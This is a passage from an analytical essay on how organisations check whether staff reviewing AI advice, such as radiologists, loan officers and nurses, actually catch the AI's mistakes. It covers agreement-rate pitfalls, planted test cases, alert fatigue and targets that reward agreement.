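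One of Prégent and Grinbaum's training exercises describes a fictional project in which AI drafts a report for any chest X-ray that it rates as normal with more than 95% confidence. The radiologist sees the draft and the confidence score, but no marked regions on the image, and can accept the report with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40% of reports this way, or 400 out of every 1,000. Even if the confidence scores were accurate, up to 20 of those 400 X-rays could be abnormal, and the radiologist would have little reason to look for them. The software later compares her signed report with its own interpretation, but that check can't catch an error she accepted from its draft.

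Such a review can also shift blame. The radiologist signed the report, so she appears responsible for the error, although the hospital chose the one-click design and set her workload. Janhonen and colleagues warn that when a tool presented as decision support actually makes the decision, nobody can properly assign responsibility for the consequences. An employer can also complete the required paperwork without changing anything. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

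The usual reply is that review can work if the reviewer has enough time, real authority and independent information. Janhonen and colleagues accept much of this. They give the example of an algorithm that recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy. The patient cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and inside. A clinician who has asked about the patient's home can correct the recommendation, but one who sees only the algorithm's data probably can't.

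The evidence supports the reply, though mostly indirectly. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists had both the mammogram and the AI's score, and they often chose not to recall women the AI had rated riskiest, so they clearly did more than approve its output. Formal authority is less reliable, as the penalties in the bonus experiment showed.

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose a loan officer needs five minutes to assess an application properly, so she can assess 96 in an eight-hour shift. If the bank sends her 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and most of her reviews can only be superficial, even if she has all the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires.

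Meeting all three conditions for every application would be expensive. A bank could instead reserve full reviews for the riskiest cases and, where the law allows, openly automate some of the rest. That would at least make clear that the bank, rather than the loan officer, was responsible for the automated decisions.

Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight policies, would put more of the burden on institutions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal, in which an institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system and then submit the plan for democratic review and approval. The review stage suits public bodies better than private firms, which have no obvious democratic body to approve their plans, but any organisation could be required to justify and evaluate its system. A hospital or bank, for example, would have to show that its own reviewers catch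 the system's mistakes under their usual workload before it counted human review as a safeguard.

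## How organisations monitor reliance and overload

An organisation that wants to show that its reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes has to measure how they respond to the system's advice. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's final decision matches the AI's. It requires only a log of both decisions, but excellent and poor reviewers can have the same rate.

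Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two clinicians each decide all 100 with its advice.

| | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts right advice** | 90 | 80 |
| **Rejects right advice** | 0 | 10 |
| **Accepts wrong advice** | 0 | 10 |
| **Corrects wrong advice** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | 90% | 90% |
| **Accuracy** | 100% | 80% |

The second clinician would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. A hospital that tracked only how often clinicians agreed with the AI, or only how often they overrode it, would see no difference between the two clinicians.

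### Changes in agreement over time

A change in someone's agreement rate can still be a useful warning. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, with two AI tools for chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 old X-rays per reader, in ten sessions over three months. Several of the researchers work for the company that supplies the monitoring platform.

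At one trust, agreement did not rise. At the other, the study's statistical model implies a rise from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The paper's summary describes this rise as a sign of automation bias, but its results section says the readers may have learned when to trust the AI. Nobody had established the right answers, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Workload could also have contributed, because the readers at the second trust were junior doctors who fitted the reviews around their clinical duties.

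The platform also charted each reader separately. At the second trust, the expected agreement rate was 70%, so each acceptance added 0.3 to a reader's running total and each rejection subtracted 0.7. A reader who accepts 70% of findings stays near zero, while one who accepts 80% reaches about 18 after 180 cases. One reader's total drifted up and another's down, but neither crossed the limit that would have indicated more than chance variation. If a total rises, the hospital has reason to examine a sample of that reader's cases, so it needs to keep them. In this study, the platform deleted the raw data for some of its other checks after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the data for the second trust.

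### Better measures and how staff could game them

| Measure | Data needed | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance of right and wrong advice, counted separately** | The right answer for a sample of cases | Write notes that make the accepted answer look justified |
| **Changes from a first judgement** | A decision recorded before the advice appears, and the right answer | Enter a careless first answer |
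| **Time per case** | Times of opening and signing | Leave the case open on screen |
| **Planted test cases** | Cases with known answers, mixed into normal work | Learn to recognise them |
| **Tests without AI** | Unaided decisions on cases with known answers | Try harder than usual, or consult another AI |
| **Number and usefulness of alerts, by role** | Alert logs showing who saw each alert, where, and what they did | Click "acknowledge" and do nothing |
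| **Reasons for overrides** | A reason for each rejection | Pick the first reason on the list, or accept the advice to avoid the question |

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that accept-or-reject measures come from research on AI that predicts a single label. These measures therefore suit a credit score better than a long memo.

The first measure in the table would distinguish the two clinicians immediately, but organisations rarely know the right answers at the time. Independent experts can judge a random sample of cases, as the panel did with Penda's red alerts. The sample must include cases where the person agreed with the AI, because only those cases can contain errors the person accepted. It must also be large. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, 500 random cases contain about 10 errors, which is enough for a rough picture of a department but too few to assess each of its 20 members. A bank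 also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Many hospitals do less than this. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did not monitor their AI at all, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. A fairly common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports afterwards. If the radiologists had seen the AI's results before writing their reports, this comparison again measures agreement. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has deployed 17 of its own radiology algorithms. They note that few published reports cover practical experience.

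Time per case is easy to record but hard to interpret. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, discusses software that outlines organs or tumours on scans for radiologists to correct. It suggests that automation bias could be the reason if the same model's accuracy score rises while radiologists spend less time on corrections. A run of easier scans would have the same effect on both measures.

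Stated reasons can mislead too. In *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)*, nurses on a maternity unit acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts. For 28% of the alerts, they chose "Will notify MD", which records an intention to contact the doctor, not whether the nurse did so. Asking for reasons only when people reject advice also makes accepting it easier than rejecting it. An organisation could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a small random sample of acceptances.

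### Measuring influence

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) propose measures based on a recorded first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. They applied these measures to four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. The clinicians answered questionnaires about old cases, and three of the studies used simulated AI.

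One of the measures, AI decision impact, compares the odds of a right decision with and without the AI:

AI decision impact = odds of being right with AI ÷ odds of being right alone

In a study of heart tracings (ECGs), clinicians were right 56% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, which is odds of 1.27 (56 to 44). The AI decision impact was 1.61, and multiplying the odds by it gives 2.05, or an accuracy of about 67% with the AI. In a study of knee scans, radiologists started at 79% accuracy and the impact was 1.06, which raises their accuracy only to about 80%.

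Final decisions matched the AI's in 79% of cases in the first study and 71% in the second. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points in one study and by 1 in the other, a difference that the agreement rates barely reflect. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the case twice, since these studies had no group that answered again without advice.

Another measure, the influence index, measures how far people's decisions move towards the AI's advice, after allowing for matches by chance. It was 0.18 for the heart tracings and zero for the knee scans. The zero is doubtful, because the paper also reports values between 0.03 and 0.18 for every subgroup of the same radiologists. Other results point more clearly to under-reliance. When the radiologists' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. Campagner and colleagues recommend telling them more about what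 the technology can do. A warning about automation bias would probably have made the radiologists' decisions worse.

These measures are better for judging a tool than for grading staff. For example, when a person's initial answer and the AI's advice are both right, she gets credit on the appropriate reliance score only if her confidence then rises. A radiologist who was already certain of the right answer therefore gets no credit. Raees and Papangelis also found no consensus among researchers on how to measure appropriate reliance, so an organisation's scores may not be comparable with published ones.

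Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice takes time, but professionals need not do it in every case. If a loan officer does this for 2 of her 40 daily applications, and each takes four minutes longer, she spends an extra eight minutes a day and the bank gets about 40 comparisons a month.

### Planted test cases

Airports already test staff with planted cases. Software projects stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real baggage and records whether the security officer notices. The officer gets feedback straight away. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who detect too few must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to screening, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

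Officers at one airport detected 88% of the planted threats, but some of the images looked fake. When 51 officers rated 600 of them, 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. An officer who learns to recognise the fake images could score well on planted threats and still miss real ones.

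Planted cases may also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. Adding displays with known answers and feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. The benefit was also largest for the type of target the researchers planted most often, so a hospital that planted only one kind of AI error might teach staff to look only for that kind.

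If planted AI errors work in the same way, they could make people less likely to stop checking a reliable system. The loan officer in the earlier example checks only when the AI errs in more than 4% of cases. If the real error rate is 2%, a check saves the bank 3 on average but saves her only 1, less than the 2 it costs her. If the bank plants errors in another 3% of cases, she faces a rate of about 5%, and checking becomes worthwhile for her too. This works only if she loses as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one.

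The airport and laboratory studies planted things for people to find, not wrong advice, so planting wrong advice remains a proposal. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK data-protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. A hospital would have to reveal each planted case before anyone acted on it. It should also plant correct advice that looks surprising, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting anything unusual.

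Individual scores are unreliable when they are based on few planted errors. If a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors in the long run and sees 20 a month, she will catch fewer than 14 in about one month a year by chance. An organisation that sent everyone who scored below 70% in a month for retraining would regularly send competent people.

### Tests without AI

An organisation can monitor deskilling by having staff decide some cases alone, but routine work may give too few cases to judge one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. A doctor who performs 500 a year would take too long to reach those numbers. The hospital could pool results across a department, or test staff on recorded cases that all contain something to find. The test would need fewer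 cases, but staff who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

### Retiring and repairing alerts

Most before-and-after results that organisations have for removing alerts and retraining staff come from conventional software and bedside monitors. The first step is to find the alerts to remove. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic searched about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

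The team ranked alerts by the number of overrides and looked for sudden changes. It also sorted them by site, role and department to see who received them. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff then discussed why people dismissed the worst alerts. One alert, which told doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, appeared 303,166 times. Staff overrode it 99% of the time, partly because it could appear before the pharmacists had finished their part. Removing the alert would lose a sensible reminder that might be useful at a different time.

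Another alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, suddenly became a problem in April 2023. According to interviews, the problem had several causes: the clinic had just ended universal masking, the alert interrupted bedside nurses although its designers had meant it for infection-control administrators, and many of the nurses thought it was outside their job. The team recommended sending it silently and only to the administrators.

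Al Wahsh and colleagues report no override figures from after the redesign, so the paper gives stronger support for its method of finding bad alerts than for the benefit of fixing them. About half of the interruptions also served regulatory or compliance purposes, which makes them harder to remove. A search that starts from overrides cannot find incorrect alerts that staff obey.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* compares prescribing before and after a hospital switched off two types of non-critical prescription alert. The change cut about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This is not surprising, since 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts unread. The result suggests that those alerts had little effect on prescribing, but not that physicians now read the remaining ones more carefully.

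Reducing the number of alarms does not always reduce alarm fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*, an intensive-care unit changed its monitors' default settings and trained its nurses. Recorded alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319, but the nurses' alarm fatigue did not improve. Only 24 nurses completed the survey both before and after the changes, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Alarms may also have needed to fall much further for nurses to notice a difference.

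Making alerts less intrusive also has a drawback, since staff may respond to them less. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* suggested replacing pop-ups with flags or delivering less urgent alerts in batches. But *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff responded far more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not. It suggests limiting how often an alert can reappear during a visit, perhaps to two or three times.

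### Retraining, new cut-offs and suspension

Training nurses to manage alarms has had promising results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 60 intensive-care nurses received a manual, and false alarms fell from 552 to 255. True alarms rose from 141 to 262, which better alarm settings would not obviously cause, so the patients may have been sicker the second time. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who received the reminder adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group did, and their own response times improved. Neither study involved AI. The closest equivalent for AI advice is Penda's coaching campaign, after which the "left in red" rate fell only among clinicians who could see the alerts.

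The maternity unit had too many alerts, some of them from faulty measurements, because a single abnormal reading could trigger one. It began to require at least two warning signs and a gap of 30 minutes between alerts. The team tracked the number of alerts, but could not tell from a lower number whether the new rule delayed help for a woman with only one warning sign. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) planned for this risk in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*. They aimed to halve one type of oxygen alarm, and also tracked how long babies' oxygen levels stayed in the target range.

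Suspending an AI tool because of how people rely on it is so far only a recommendation. The ICO advises organisations to have a fall-back option and to agree how long they can use it while developers fix the system. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a checklist from the EDPS (2026), the EU's data-protection supervisor, covers whether operators have the authority to suspend automated output and whether the organisation investigates the causes of failures. Neither document specifies a level of over-reliance at which a tool should be suspended. Luis and colleagues did not test what a hospital should do after a warning from their platform. Testing staff without the tool would help organisations decide whether to suspend it, because suspension is safe only if staff can still do the work.

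### Surveillance and targets that reward agreement

Most of these measures record individuals at work. Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A log of every click can reveal who is slow after a night shift as well as who accepts wrong advice. Watching people may improve their work somewhat. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched images raised overall detection, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

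Dividing the monitoring among several people could limit how much any one manager sees. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes such a division for a hiring system that rates video interviews. One overseer checks individual applicants for problems such as poor audio, another looks for shifts in the ratings of whole groups, and a compliance team decides whether a reported problem is unfair. A similar division would let a hospital track reliance by department and look at individual records only when a department's results change.

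Targets can do more harm than the monitoring itself. Suppose the hospital in the first example requires 95% agreement with the AI. The second clinician could meet the target by accepting five more correct recommendations, which would raise her accuracy to 85%. The first clinician already accepts every correct recommendation, so she could meet it only by accepting five incorrect ones, which would lower her accuracy to 95%. A minimum override rate would be no better, because once the AI improved, staff would have to reject correct recommendations to meet it.

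Speed targets can also indirectly reward agreement with the AI, since overruling it usually takes longer than accepting its answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the AI should not harm the careers of staff measured on throughput. The EU supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* similarly calls for operators to be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions", according to Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025).

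Airports attach consequences to individual screeners' scores for spotting planted guns. This is easier to defend than attaching them to agreement rates, because the gun is certainly there, whereas an agreement rate doesn't measure whether staff were right to agree with the AI. An employer that wants to reward staff for how they use AI should reward correct decisions on cases with known answers, including some where the AI was right and some where it was wrong.
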